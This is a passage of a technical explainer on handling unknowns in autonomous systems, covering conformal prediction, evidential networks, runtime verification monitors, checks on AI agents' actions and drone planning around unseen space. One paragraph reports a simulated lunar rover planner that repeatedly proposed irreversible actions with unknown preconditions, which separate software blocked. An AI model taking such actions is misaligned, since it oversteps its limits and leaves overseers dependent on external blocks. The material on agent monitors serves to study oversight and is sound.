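| Person pushing a bicycle | 4.9, 1.9, 2.2 | Pedestrian, bicycle | Allow for either kind of movement |
| Distant blur | 2.3, 2.0, 2.1 | All three | Slow down and get a clearer view |
| Deer | 3.6, 3.1, 3.9 | Empty | Treat as an unrecognised obstacle |

A full set means the evidence rules out no label, so a better image may help. An empty set means no trained label fits, which a better image may only confirm. A system that recorded both as "unknown" would lose this distinction.

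The choice of measure also affects which sets the system can produce. If engineers use 1 minus the softmax probability, a three-class system with a fixed probability cut-off cannot produce both empty and full sets. An empty set requires a cut-off above one third, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least that high, while a full set requires a cut-off of one third or lower. This measure would also usually give the deer the single label "vehicle", because its softmax probability for that class is 0.926.

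The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 19 calibration objects and the new one is equally likely. The new object's distance to its true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

Driving often violates this condition. Engineers may calibrate in summer and drive in snow, and a hundred video frames of one truck are not a hundred separate examples. A deer violates it more fundamentally, because "deer" is not among the possible labels. The empty set in the table is useful, but the guarantee does not ensure that result.

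The method can limit false alarms. If all objects are familiar and exchangeable, at most 10% of sets will be empty, because every empty set omits the true label. The method does not similarly limit missed unknowns. The 90% is also an average over all objects. If 900 of 1,000 objects are vehicles and 100 are pedestrians, a system could reach 90% by always including the right label for vehicles and never for pedestrians. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough examples of each. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration examples. With fewer, the set has to include every label.

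### Networks that output evidence

Evidential deep learning aims to make a network output its uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces softmax with a layer that outputs non-negative evidence e for each of K classes. If S is K plus the sum of all the evidence, the belief in a class is its evidence divided by S, and the uncertainty is u = K/S. The beliefs and u add up to 1, like the belief masses on an occupancy grid.

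| Evidence for three classes | Probabilities | Uncertainty share u |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

Softmax would give the same output for the first two rows, but this method separates missing evidence from conflicting evidence. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) applies the method to a learned sensor model and calls u the "unknown state".

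Sensoy and colleagues trained their evidential network to reduce errors and penalized evidence for wrong classes. The penalty reached full strength after ten passes through the data. They tested the network on a rotated image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified the image as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

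The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs will produce little evidence. Critics object that training on familiar images does not ensure this, and that u does not measure missing knowledge even on familiar images. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that many versions of the method train the network towards a fixed target. In the common version, S approaches K + 1/λ for familiar inputs, where λ is the weight engineers give the penalty. With ten classes, u approaches 0.5 if λ is 0.1 and 0.09 if λ is 0.01, whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. Missing knowledge should shrink as data accumulate, but in the paper's experiments the reported uncertainty hardly changed with more data, even though accuracy rose.

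Removing the penalty causes the opposite problem. According to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), the distributions that minimise evidential losses put all their probability on a single point, which leaves no uncertainty. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that when a network outputs zero evidence for a training example, the signal for adjusting the network vanishes, so it cannot learn from the examples for which it has the least evidence. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, find that the method also mixes uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from missing knowledge.

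Defenders mostly reply that u is useful even if it is not an exact measure. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* treats it as a practical proxy, helped by stopping training early and rewarding the model for spreading its confidence. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that u does not fall to zero with unlimited data and reinterpret it as distributional uncertainty, the spread of the class probabilities that a single trained network predicts for an input. They support this by showing that u closely follows two established measures of that spread. This is weak evidence, because all three numbers come from the same network output and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. They also found that u rose as they corrupted images with noise and snow, which is more informative.

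Their detection results are mixed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The table gives the average and standard deviation when u was the detection score:

| Unfamiliar images | Liu and colleagues' method | Best earlier evidential method |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92.6 ± 6.0 | 85.0 ± 1.2 |
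| Photographs from 100 other classes | 85.4 ± 5.1 | 87.7 ± 0.3 |

The new method did better on house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, and slightly worse on other everyday objects. Its results also varied much more between runs.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them, so a score can do this well even if its magnitude has no meaning. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar data efficiently. An engineer can therefore use u as an alarm after choosing a threshold on test data, but should not read u = 0.3 as "30% unknown" or combine it with belief masses from a physical sensor as if they had the same meaning.

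Shen and colleagues also tested a fix: they trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers. Its uncertainty fell as data increased, and it was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and likely mistakes. The extra training takes a lot of computation, but the uncertainty value has a clearer meaning because it reflects how much the answer depends on which data the network was trained on.

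Conformal prediction can also use evidential scores, as *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) does. The coverage guarantee comes from the calibration step, so it holds whether or not u measures missing knowledge.

### Objects that were never detected

All these methods need an object to score. The images in Li and Liu's tests were already selected, but a car's software first has to find an object in a scene. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise her. If it had never detected her, there would have been no label, probability or uncertainty share to compare with a threshold.

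Suppose a detector finds 80% of unfamiliar objects on the road, and the software flags 95% of the detected ones as unknown. In a test on selected images, the missed-unknown rate would be 5%. On the road it would be 24%, because out of every 100 unfamiliar objects, the detector misses 20 and the software mislabels another 4. The false-alarm rate must also cover the whole scene, including shadows and reflections that the detector mistakes for objects. Neither study measured either rate on road scenes, so their results are weak evidence of how many unknown objects a car would miss.

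Lowering the classifier's threshold cannot recover the 20 undetected objects. The system needs another source of evidence, such as lidar returns that show something solid without identifying it. It can also require positive evidence that the road is clear, so that an empty list of objects does not count as a clear path. The robot with certificates required this kind of evidence before each step.

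### Abstention by language models

A language model also ends in a softmax, but over fragments of text. It can therefore produce the words "I don't know", which a vehicle classifier cannot. The probability of those words depends on how well they continue the text, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model has the answer.

Scoring can discourage abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, then by Chow's reasoning the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A fair test also has to include both answerable and unanswerable questions. The missed-unknown rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A model that declines every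 question has a missed-unknown rate of 0% but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions, may also have no variable for something the task depends on. For example, a travel-booking agent could be certain of a flight's dates and price but have no variable for whether the passenger needs a visa. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) reviewed designs for agents that act on their own initiative and found that they handle uncertainty as confidence over variables already in the task, instead of as "a first-class representation of what is missing". Of the six categories of design it compared, only one even partly supported discovering such gaps. This classification of published work is the paper's own, and the paper argues for a different approach. It did not measure how often agents fail to abstain.

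The simulated lunar rover provides some direct evidence from 2026. Its planning model repeatedly proposed irreversible actions with unknown preconditions, and separate software had to block them, so the planner was not a sufficient safeguard by itself. Calculating a missed-unknown rate would also require the number of times the planner correctly withheld such actions.

### When the detector of unknowns is also learned

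Most of the detectors in this section are learned models or depend on one, so they can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the classifier. If a detector uses the same features as the classifier, as in the test with cats and dogs, the two may fail on the same objects, and the detector then adds little protection.

Certification offers limited help. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying software with learned components. Standards work has continued since then, but engineers still cannot collect a representative sample of objects that nobody has thought of. Testers choose every unfamiliar object in a test set, so a low missed-unknown rate on that set may not hold for other kinds of objects.

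So the absence of an alarm from such a detector is weak evidence that an object is familiar. As with the hold on the Qantas flight, a value should not change from unknown back to known just because the alarm stops. That change should require evidence that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses, such as a measurement from another type of sensor or a check that the object's movement fits its label.

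## Building monitors that can answer undecided

A detector of unfamiliar objects judges one image at a time, but many safety requirements concern the order of events over a whole run. For example, a robot must not enter a hazardous zone before it has clearance. Engineers check such requirements by runtime verification, in which a monitor reads events as they happen and outputs a verdict on whether the requirement holds. But the requirement covers the entire run, which may have no planned end, and the monitor has only the events so far.

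### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Engineers often write these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Four are enough here:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A holds now and at every later step | The robot always stays below 2 metres per second |
| Eventually A | A holds now or at some later step | The robot eventually returns to its dock |
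| Next A | A holds at the next step | The robot docks at the next step |
| Once A | A holds now or held at some earlier step | The robot has received clearance |

The rule about the zone becomes "always: if the robot is in the zone, then once it had clearance".

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave LTL a three-valued meaning for unfinished runs. The verdict is true if every continuation of the run satisfies the requirement, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. These continuations include sequences of events that the robot would never produce, because the monitor uses no model of how the robot works.

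A monitor does not have to examine the continuations one by one. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, describe the standard construction, which turns the requirement and its negation into two finite machines. One tracks whether any continuation could still satisfy the requirement, and the other tracks whether any could still violate it. The two answers determine the verdict:

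| Step | Event | Could the run still satisfy the rule? | Could it still violate the rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot leaves its dock | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| 2 | It stops at the entrance to the zone | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| 3 | The controller grants clearance | Yes | No | True |
| 4 | The robot enters the zone | Yes | No | True |

If the robot had entered at step 3 without clearance, the verdict would have become false, and a clearance at step 4 would not have changed it. If the robot waited at the entrance forever, the verdict would stay undecided forever, even though the robot was obeying the rule.

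As the rule is written, one clearance covers every later visit, so the verdict becomes true as soon as the controller grants clearance. If each visit needed its own clearance, the verdict could never become true, because the robot could always break the rule on some later visit.

A monitor changes this "undecided" verdict only when new evidence arrives, which is one of the conditions for a first-class unknown. The verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent, so the monitor never has to withdraw one, provided it received the events correctly.

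Engineers cannot always work out the verdict on a compound requirement from the verdicts on its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) repeats an example from Bauer and his colleagues. Before any event, "the gate is eventually open" and "the gate is eventually not open" are both undecided. Joined by "or", they are true, because the first event will settle one of them. "The gate is eventually open or the lamp is eventually off" also has two undecided parts, but the whole statement is undecided. No table for "or" can give both results, which is the same problem that Kleene's tables had with the robot's door. To get the earliest verdict, engineers have to build one monitor for the whole requirement.

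Amjad and colleagues conclude that "undecided" marks a run to which the logic has not yet assigned a truth value, and is not itself a third truth value. That is a fair account of the logic, but a robot's software still has to store "undecided" as a placeholder and do something while it lasts.

### An open future and a missing observation

At the entrance to the zone, the verdict is undecided because it depends on what happens next. Suppose the radio link carrying clearances to the monitor fails at step 3, and the robot enters at step 4. The robot obeyed the rule if the controller granted clearance during the outage, and broke it otherwise. The verdict is again undecided, but waiting will not help. The events that matter are in the past, so someone has to read the controller's log.

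The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) cover both situations by defining a verdict as what an observer knows. Engineers supply a model of the system and specify which events the observer can detect. The verdict is true if the requirement holds in every execution of the model that matches the observations so far, and false if it fails in every one. The version by Bauer and his colleagues is the special case in which the observer can detect every event and the model allows any sequence of events.

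To compute these verdicts, the monitor keeps a list of every state the system could be in. After the gap in the radio link, the list for the zone contains "cleared" and "not cleared". When the robot enters, these become "obeyed" and "violated". Such a monitor can be large, because a system with ten states has up to 1,024 possible lists.

The definition can also be used to separate the two reasons for "undecided". For each history that matches the observations, an engineer can work out what the verdict would be if the monitor had received every event. If the verdict would be undecided for every history, the only reason is that the future is open. If it would be true or false for at least one, missing observations are part of the reason. The robot waiting at the entrance with a working link has one possible history, and its verdict is undecided. After the gap and the entry, there are two possible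 histories, and the verdict is true for one and false for the other. A system that logged the reason with the verdict could wait in the first case and request the missing record in the second.

A model of the system can also let a monitor reach verdicts that would be impossible without one. In one of Bollig's examples, a system runs normally until either an error or a success signal occurs, and its model rules out any error after the signal. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. Without the model, the monitor could never return "true", because an error might always come later. With the model, it returns "true" when the signal arrives. If the model is wrong, however, the verdict can be wrong too, and the monitor will never revise it.

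### A fault that nobody can diagnose

In some systems no amount of waiting reveals a fault. Bollig compares several in which the observer receives a normal signal or an alarm at each step but cannot detect the fault directly:

| What the observer receives after the fault | When the observer can diagnose it |
|---|---|
| One more normal signal, then a permanent alarm | Two steps after the fault |
| Normal signals for any finite time, then a permanent alarm | Eventually, but with no limit on the delay |
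| Normal signals forever | Never |

In the third system, a run with a fault produces exactly the same signals as a run without one. This could happen with a cracked bearing if the only sensor measures motor speed and the crack doesn't affect it. No observation can rule out either run, so the verdict on "no fault ever occurs" stays undecided. Researchers call such a sequence of observations "ugly", meaning that no further observation can lead to a verdict.

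The observed signals are equally likely in both runs, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a crack at the value set by the designers' failure rate. That probability may still help engineers decide when to replace the bearing, but it would be the same if nobody had monitored the motor. To detect the crack, they need another sensor.

Before deployment, designers can check whether a monitor could always diagnose a fault within a set number of steps. They search the system model for two runs that look identical to the observer for that many steps after the fault, although only one contains it. If such a pair exists, no monitor can guarantee a diagnosis within that delay. Bollig notes that this search is efficient for systems with finitely many states that move in discrete steps. Once a model includes exact times, many questions about what an observer knows have no general algorithm.

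### A missing report is not a negative one

Standard LTL monitors have a weakness of their own. They treat any fact that an event does not mention as false, which Ferrando and Malvone consider unsafe for autonomous systems with faulty or limited sensors. Their example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels at a nuclear facility with a camera and a radiation sensor. They give the monitor five events:

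1. Nothing reported.
2. The rover is at barrel 1.
3. The rover is at barrel 2 and heads back to base for decontamination.
4. Nothing reported.
5. The rover signals a warning.

One rule forbids the rover from returning to base unless there is gamma radiation. Event 3 records a return and no gamma radiation, so the standard verdict is false. Another rule requires the rover, at some point, to inspect a barrel, find no cut in it and go on to the next one. Event 2 has no record of a cut and event 3 records the rover at barrel 2, so the standard verdict is true.

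Both verdicts depend on something no sensor reported. If the radiation sensor was off, the rover may have been right to leave. If the camera was off, nobody checked barrel 1 for cuts, and the monitor has reported a pass when the result was unknown. Since the verdict "true" is permanent, later events would not correct it.

Ferrando and Malvone address this by replacing each fact with two, such as "gamma radiation present" and "gamma radiation absent". If an event contains neither, the original fact is unknown. The rover then violates the rule about returning to base only if it returns while a sensor explicitly reports no gamma radiation. Engineers can also specify which facts the monitor cannot tell apart, such as whether a mark on a barrel in a camera image is a cut or a rust stain.

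The sensors then have to send negative reports as well as positive ones, since silence could also come from a dead sensor.

### Requirements that never become true

Missing data is the less common reason for "undecided". A robot that has stayed below 2 metres per second for a year could exceed the limit at the next step, so the verdict on "always below 2 metres per second" can become false but never true. Logicians call this a safety requirement, because any violation shows up after finitely many events. Other requirements behave differently:

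| Requirement | Can become true | Can become false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always stays below the limit | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually returns to its dock | Yes | No |
| The robot returns to its dock again and again, forever | No | No |
| The robot docks at the next step, or docks again and again forever | Yes, but only at the next step | No |

For a safety requirement like the speed limit, "undecided" is therefore the normal verdict while the system works properly. The robot cannot treat it as a command to stop, or it would never move. It is also a poor warning, since the verdict is the same at 0.5 metres per second as at 1.99. Engineers who want time to react can monitor a stricter limit, such as 1.5 metres per second, and treat its violation as the warning.

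Bollig defines a requirement as monitorable if a verdict remains possible from every point in a run. The first two requirements in the table are monitorable and the last two are not. A monitor can reach a verdict on the fourth, but the requirement stays undecided forever if the robot does not dock at the next step.

Bauer and his colleagues also checked how common such requirements are. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that they examined 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns and found 43 (44%) for which the monitor answers "undecided" whatever it observes. If they counted non-monitorable formulas, the monitor might still reach a verdict on a few of the 43 in some runs, as with the fourth requirement in the table. Either way, a monitor of this kind can't reliably check a large share of what engineers commonly want to specify.

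Adding a deadline to a requirement often lets a monitor reach a verdict. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A monitor can never declare a violation, because the grant may still come, and it can never declare success, because a later request may go unanswered. (The paper uses a stricter definition of "monitorable" than Bollig, but this requirement fails both.) If the grant must come within five time units, a monitor can report a violation as soon as five units pass without one. The deadline changes the requirement, since a grant after six units would satisfy only the original. Engineers probably wanted a deadline anyway for a robot waiting for clearance or a car waiting for its brakes to respond.

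### Predicting the verdict

Fischer proposes a different solution for requirements without a deadline. His monitor always outputs true or false, together with a confidence level, and may change its answer as the run continues. It relies on three assumptions:

- The system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and never changes.
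- The monitor receives the exact state at every step.
- The designers know a lower limit on the probability of every transition that can occur. They do not need to know how many states there are.

The monitor builds a small Markov chain from the states and transitions it has observed, and sets the transition probabilities to match the observed frequencies. Among all chains that meet the assumptions, this one makes the observed run most likely. Fischer then proves a zero-one law for this chain, meaning that the probability that the run will go on to satisfy the requirement is either 0 or 1. The monitor outputs false if the probability is 0 and true if it is 1.

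A patrol robot shows why. Suppose it must visit its charger again and again, and it has so far alternated between rooms A and B. The chain built from this run contains only A and B, so the robot would move between them forever and the verdict is false. Suppose it then goes from B to the charger and back to A. The charger is now part of the loop. A Markov chain that keeps moving around a finite loop visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, so the verdict becomes true. (The method needs the latest state to have occurred before, which is why the run has to return to A first.)

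The confidence level comes from comparing the observed chain with the best rival that would give the opposite verdict. While the robot alternates between A and B, the best rival has an exit to the charger that the robot has not yet taken. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1, the chance of missing such an exit n times is at most 0.9 to the power n. The observed chain is then more likely than its rival by a factor of at least 1/0.9ⁿ:

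| Times the robot has left each room | Factor in favour of "false" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 194 |
| 100 | About 37,600 |

Fischer proves that, under the assumptions, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit. But the monitor does not signal when the verdict has become correct.

The result depends heavily on the lower limit. If the true probability of going to the charger is 0.001, a robot has a 90% chance of missing the exit 100 times in a row, and a factor of 37,600 would be badly misleading. The other assumptions are also demanding. The robot's behaviour must stay the same, but it changes as the battery ages. The monitor must also receive the exact state at every step, so it has none of the missing observations that make Bollig's examples difficult.

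Fischer considered reporting the probability that the run will satisfy the requirement, but rejected it because that probability is defined only if the system was drawn at random from a set of possible systems, and engineers design their systems. A Bayesian would reply that a distribution over possible systems can describe the engineer's uncertainty without any random draw, and that a lower limit on every transition is also a strong prior assumption. Both methods give an operator more information than "undecided" when the requirement can never reach a verdict. A predicted "true" still differs from a permanent "true", and software that stores both as the same value would lose that difference.

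### When the check itself fails

A check on a language-model agent that takes actions such as issuing refunds can also fail to produce a verdict for more mundane reasons. Before the agent acts, a separate program can check the action against written rules. That program may crash, fail to reach the database that holds the rules, or find a rule that it cannot read. Engineers usually design the system either to deny the action in these cases (fail closed) or to allow it (fail open).

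Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a third status is necessary. If a check reaches no verdict on an action, the record marks the action "unevaluated" and counts it as neither compliant nor a violation. They have built this status into their open-source library for checking agents.

They present "unevaluated" alongside failing open and failing closed, but those two determine whether the action goes ahead, while "unevaluated" describes what anyone learned about it. If the system fails closed, an unevaluated refund is refused. If it fails open, the customer gets the money and nobody has checked whether the rules allowed it. A useful log therefore records both that the refund was unevaluated and whether it was paid.

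The timing of the check also matters because some agent software can intervene only after an action, by withholding its result from the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this cannot enforce a rule on an irreversible action. For example, a fail-closed check that runs after a refund has been issued does not recover the money.

The status also changes the compliance rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions under a fail-open system. The check fails to run on 100 of them and finds 9 violations among the other 900, so 891 actions passed:

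| Treatment of the 100 unevaluated actions | Calculation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 991 / 1,000 | 99.1% |
| Leave them out | 891 / 900 | 99.0% |
| Count them as violations | 891 / 1,000 | 89.1% |

Counting unevaluated actions as passes makes little difference here, but the error grows as the check leaves more actions unevaluated. If the check had failed to evaluate 900 of 1,000 actions and found 9 violations among the other 100, counting the 900 as passes would still give 99.1% compliance, while leaving them out would give 91%. If the check never ran, counting every action as a pass would give 100%.

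Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the unevaluated actions out of the compliance rate. This is the best of the three options for a single figure, but it assumes that the unevaluated actions resemble the others. Checks may well crash more often on long or unusual requests, which could also be the most likely to lead to violations. If 20 of the 100 unevaluated actions were violations, the true rate would be 97.1%. The evidence shows only that the rate for all 1,000 actions is between 89.1% and 99.1%, so the compliance rate should appear with the number of unevaluated actions.

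The status also covers only failures that the software detects. In an earlier version of the library, two components stored the same data in different formats. A rule about personal information worked during enforcement, but when measuring compliance, the library could not find the field and silently evaluated the rule as false. The same contract therefore produced two compliance rates. No check had crashed, so nothing would have marked those actions as unevaluated. The developers fixed this by converting all data to one format.

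## Choosing what the system does while it does not know

A vehicle is always doing something, even while a monitor reports "undecided" or part of its map is blank. If nobody has chosen a response for that time, the vehicle will usually carry on as before. Designers can choose from six main responses, and each has a weakness:

| Response | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A warehouse robot halts when its laser scanner goes silent | The stopped machine may be in the way |
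| Slow down | A car approaches the crest of a hill at a lower speed | The lower speed may still be too high |
| Look again | A robot turns its camera towards the far side of a shelf | Another look may add nothing |
| Fall back to a simpler function | An aircraft switches off an automatic protection that relies on a failed sensor | The crew loses that protection |
| Hand over to a person | A delivery robot asks a remote operator whether a crossing is clear | The person needs time and information |
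| Continue within a bound | A drone keeps flying, but only through space it has seen | The bound rests on assumptions that may be false |

A system can combine these, for example by slowing down while it looks again and stopping if the second look fails. Four questions do most of the work of choosing between them, and a warehouse robot and an airliner give very different answers:

| Question | Robot with a dead laser scanner | Airliner whose airspeed sensors disagree |
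|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe state? | Yes, standing still | Only on the ground |
| How soon must the system reach it? | Before it leaves the floor it has seen to be clear | Landing may take an hour, and the aircraft has to fly safely until then |
| Can it get more evidence? | A person can walk over and check | The crew can compare other instruments |
| Does waiting create a hazard? | Rarely, unless the robot blocks a fire exit | Yes, because fuel runs down |
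| Suitable response | Stop and call for help | Use simpler controls, hold a pitch and thrust suited to the aircraft's weight and height, and land |

"Stop if unsure" is therefore a good rule for the robot but can't be applied to the airliner. A small drone is an intermediate case because it can stop and hover, but something may fly or drive into it while it hovers.

### Stopping inside space the vehicle has seen

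For a ground vehicle, the second question has a fairly exact answer. Suppose a car's sensors have found the road free for a distance d. The car travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers v × t before the brakes act and v² / (2a) while they do, so it stops inside the free stretch if:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

The highest speed that satisfies this is:

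v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 30 metres visible, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is √(9 + 360) − 3 = 16.2 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. The car covers 8.1 metres while reacting and 21.9 while braking. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Conditions | Highest speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| As above | 16.2 |
| 15 metres visible | 10.7 |
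| 60 metres visible | 24.0 |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 13.9 |
| Braking at 3 metres per second squared, on a slippery road | 12.0 |

The road's grip may be unknown, so the braking rate can be unknown too. A cautious designer would use the lowest plausible rate until the car has evidence of better grip.

The same arithmetic limits when the car can hand control to a person. If someone needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, a car at 16.2 metres per second travels 81 metres in that time, but its sensors have covered only the first 30. It therefore has to slow down or stop before handing over.

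### Objects that come out of hidden space

The formula assumes that ground the car has seen to be free stays free until the car stops. At 16.2 metres per second, the car takes 3.2 seconds to stop. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 16 metres in that time, so one who was just out of sight at the start could be halfway down the stretch assumed to be free.

To allow for a cyclist riding straight towards it, the car needs room for its own stopping distance plus the distance the cyclist covers while the car stops, 5 × (t + v/a). This lowers the limit from 16.2 to 11.8 metres per second. Even then, the car only ensures that it has stopped by the time the cyclist reaches it.

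Parked vehicles are harder because they hide people right beside the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, one metre from the car's path, at 1.5 metres per second. The pedestrian reaches the path in 0.67 seconds. The car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 1 metre per second or less. If the car moves over to leave a gap of three metres, the pedestrian needs two seconds and the maximum speed rises to 9 metres per second. Moving over helps far more than a modest reduction in speed, but many streets have no room for it.

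Planners generalise this reasoning with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every place an object could get to in a given time. If hidden objects move no faster than u, after s seconds they can be at most u × s outside the region that hid them. The planner expands the unseen region by that distance and keeps the vehicle out of the expanded region.

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) applies this to drones. Its planner divides each flight into short pieces and expands the unseen region separately for each piece. In flights with real moving obstacles, it assumed that obstacles moved at no more than 0.6 metres per second, and added 0.3 metres for errors and 0.45 metres for the drone's radius. If each piece lasted half a second, the margin would be 1.05 metres during the first piece and 2.25 metres during the fifth. A planner that used the largest margin throughout would rule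 out gaps that the drone could safely pass through straight away. If the route leads into unseen space, the planner works back along it to the last point outside the largest margin and plans to stop there.

Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone will not hit a moving object before the end of its current plan, on several conditions:

- No object exceeds the assumed top speed.
- The errors in each object's estimated position are within the assumed limit.
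- The software does not underestimate any object's size.
- The drone follows its plan exactly.
- Every moving object that the software is not yet tracking is entirely inside unseen space.

The last condition is the easiest to break. An object can be in plain view before the software recognises that it moves, and until then neither the margin for tracked objects nor the margin for unseen space covers it. In one of the real flights, the software started tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of attempts to find a new plan failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone did not collide, but the proof did not apply at that moment.

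Reachable sets are a worst-case rule, so the Bayesian reply about rare obstacles applies to them too, and a strict bound would bring cars almost to a halt in a city. But the bound needs less information, because it depends on how fast people can move and not on how many are behind the van. Designers still have to judge what speed to assume, and a limit of 1.5 metres per second leaves out anyone who runs.

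### A fast plan with a safe one in reserve

Drone researchers faced a simpler problem with unseen space long before planners could handle moving obstacles in this way. If a drone plans only through space it has seen to be free, and every plan must end at a standstill, it has to fly slowly enough to stop within that space, which is often small. If it treats unseen space as free, it can fly faster but may find a wall where it planned to go.

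Tordesillas, Lopez and How (2019), in *FASTER*, avoided this choice by computing two trajectories in every planning cycle:

1. The planner computes a fast trajectory towards the goal, which may pass through unseen space.
2. It picks a point a short way along that trajectory, far enough ahead that the next cycle will probably finish before the drone gets there.
3. From that point, it computes a safe trajectory that stays in known free space and ends at a standstill.
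4. It commits the drone to the fast trajectory up to the chosen point, followed by the safe one. It rejects this commitment if the first part touches unseen space.
5. If the next cycle fails or takes too long, the drone continues with its existing commitment and comes to rest in space it has seen.

The drone therefore never commits to flying through unseen space. It follows the fast trajectory only for the short stretch before the chosen point, where it no longer has to brake for an end point it will probably never reach. The limit on stopping distance still applies, but FASTER lets the drone fly closer to it.

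Tordesillas and colleagues compared FASTER with seven other planners in ten simulated forests. Four of the results bear on unseen space:

| Planner | Successful runs, out of 10 | Average distance flown (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, unseen space treated as occupied | 9 | 155.8 |
| Random search, unseen space treated as free | 9 | 105.3 |
| The team's previous planner | 10 | 84.5 |
| FASTER | 10 | 77.6 |

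The first two planners use the same search method, so the comparison between them is the clearest. Treating unseen space as occupied made flights 48% longer and did not increase the number that succeeded. FASTER's lead over both is harder to interpret because it also uses a different search method, and another team supplied some of the figures. FASTER's average flight time was 29.2 seconds, compared with 61.2 seconds for its developers' previous planner.

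In real flights around poles, tables and cardboard boxes, the drone reached 3.6 metres per second, although an external motion-capture system helped it to track its position. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, reports flights at up to 7.8 metres per second and tests of the planner on a wheeled robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second.

### What later planners have improved

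FASTER assumes that space the drone has seen to be free stays free. Kondo, Tordesillas, How and colleagues point out that several later planners make the same assumption. One of them, SUPER (2025), keeps FASTER's pair of trajectories and computes them faster, but it penalises breaches of its limits instead of forbidding them.

Kondo and colleagues ran all three planners in simulated forests with no moving obstacles. In the densest forest, FASTER reached the goal without a collision in 7 of 10 runs, or 8 of 10 after they corrected how it enforced speed limits. SUPER and SANDO succeeded in all 10. SANDO was the fastest, averaging 22.2 seconds, compared with about 25 for SUPER and 28 to 31 for FASTER. Part of the progress since 2019 is in computing speed, which lets a drone revise its plan more often.

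The larger change is that SANDO can handle moving obstacles. In simulations where about two-thirds of the obstacles moved, its success depended heavily on what it knew about them:

| Number of obstacles | Success with true obstacle positions | Success with the drone's own camera only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 40% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so 40% means four successes. Runs in the right-hand column failed mainly because the software detected moving obstacles too late. The camera's narrow field of view also left much of the scene unseen. Kondo and colleagues report six safe flights with real drones among fixed obstacles and twelve among moving ones, in much smaller spaces than the simulated forest. Planning around unseen space now works well in these tests, but the system is weaker at recognising what is in the space the drone can see.

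Looking again can be risky for a drone with one camera. *Perception-aware Planning for Quadrotor Flight in Unknown and Feature-limited Environments* (2025) covers drones that navigate with only a camera and motion sensors. These drones estimate their position by tracking visible features, such as the corner of a door frame. If a drone turns away from the only features in a bare corridor to look into an unseen area, it may lose track of where it is. The planner has to account for both this risk and what the drone may learn by looking.

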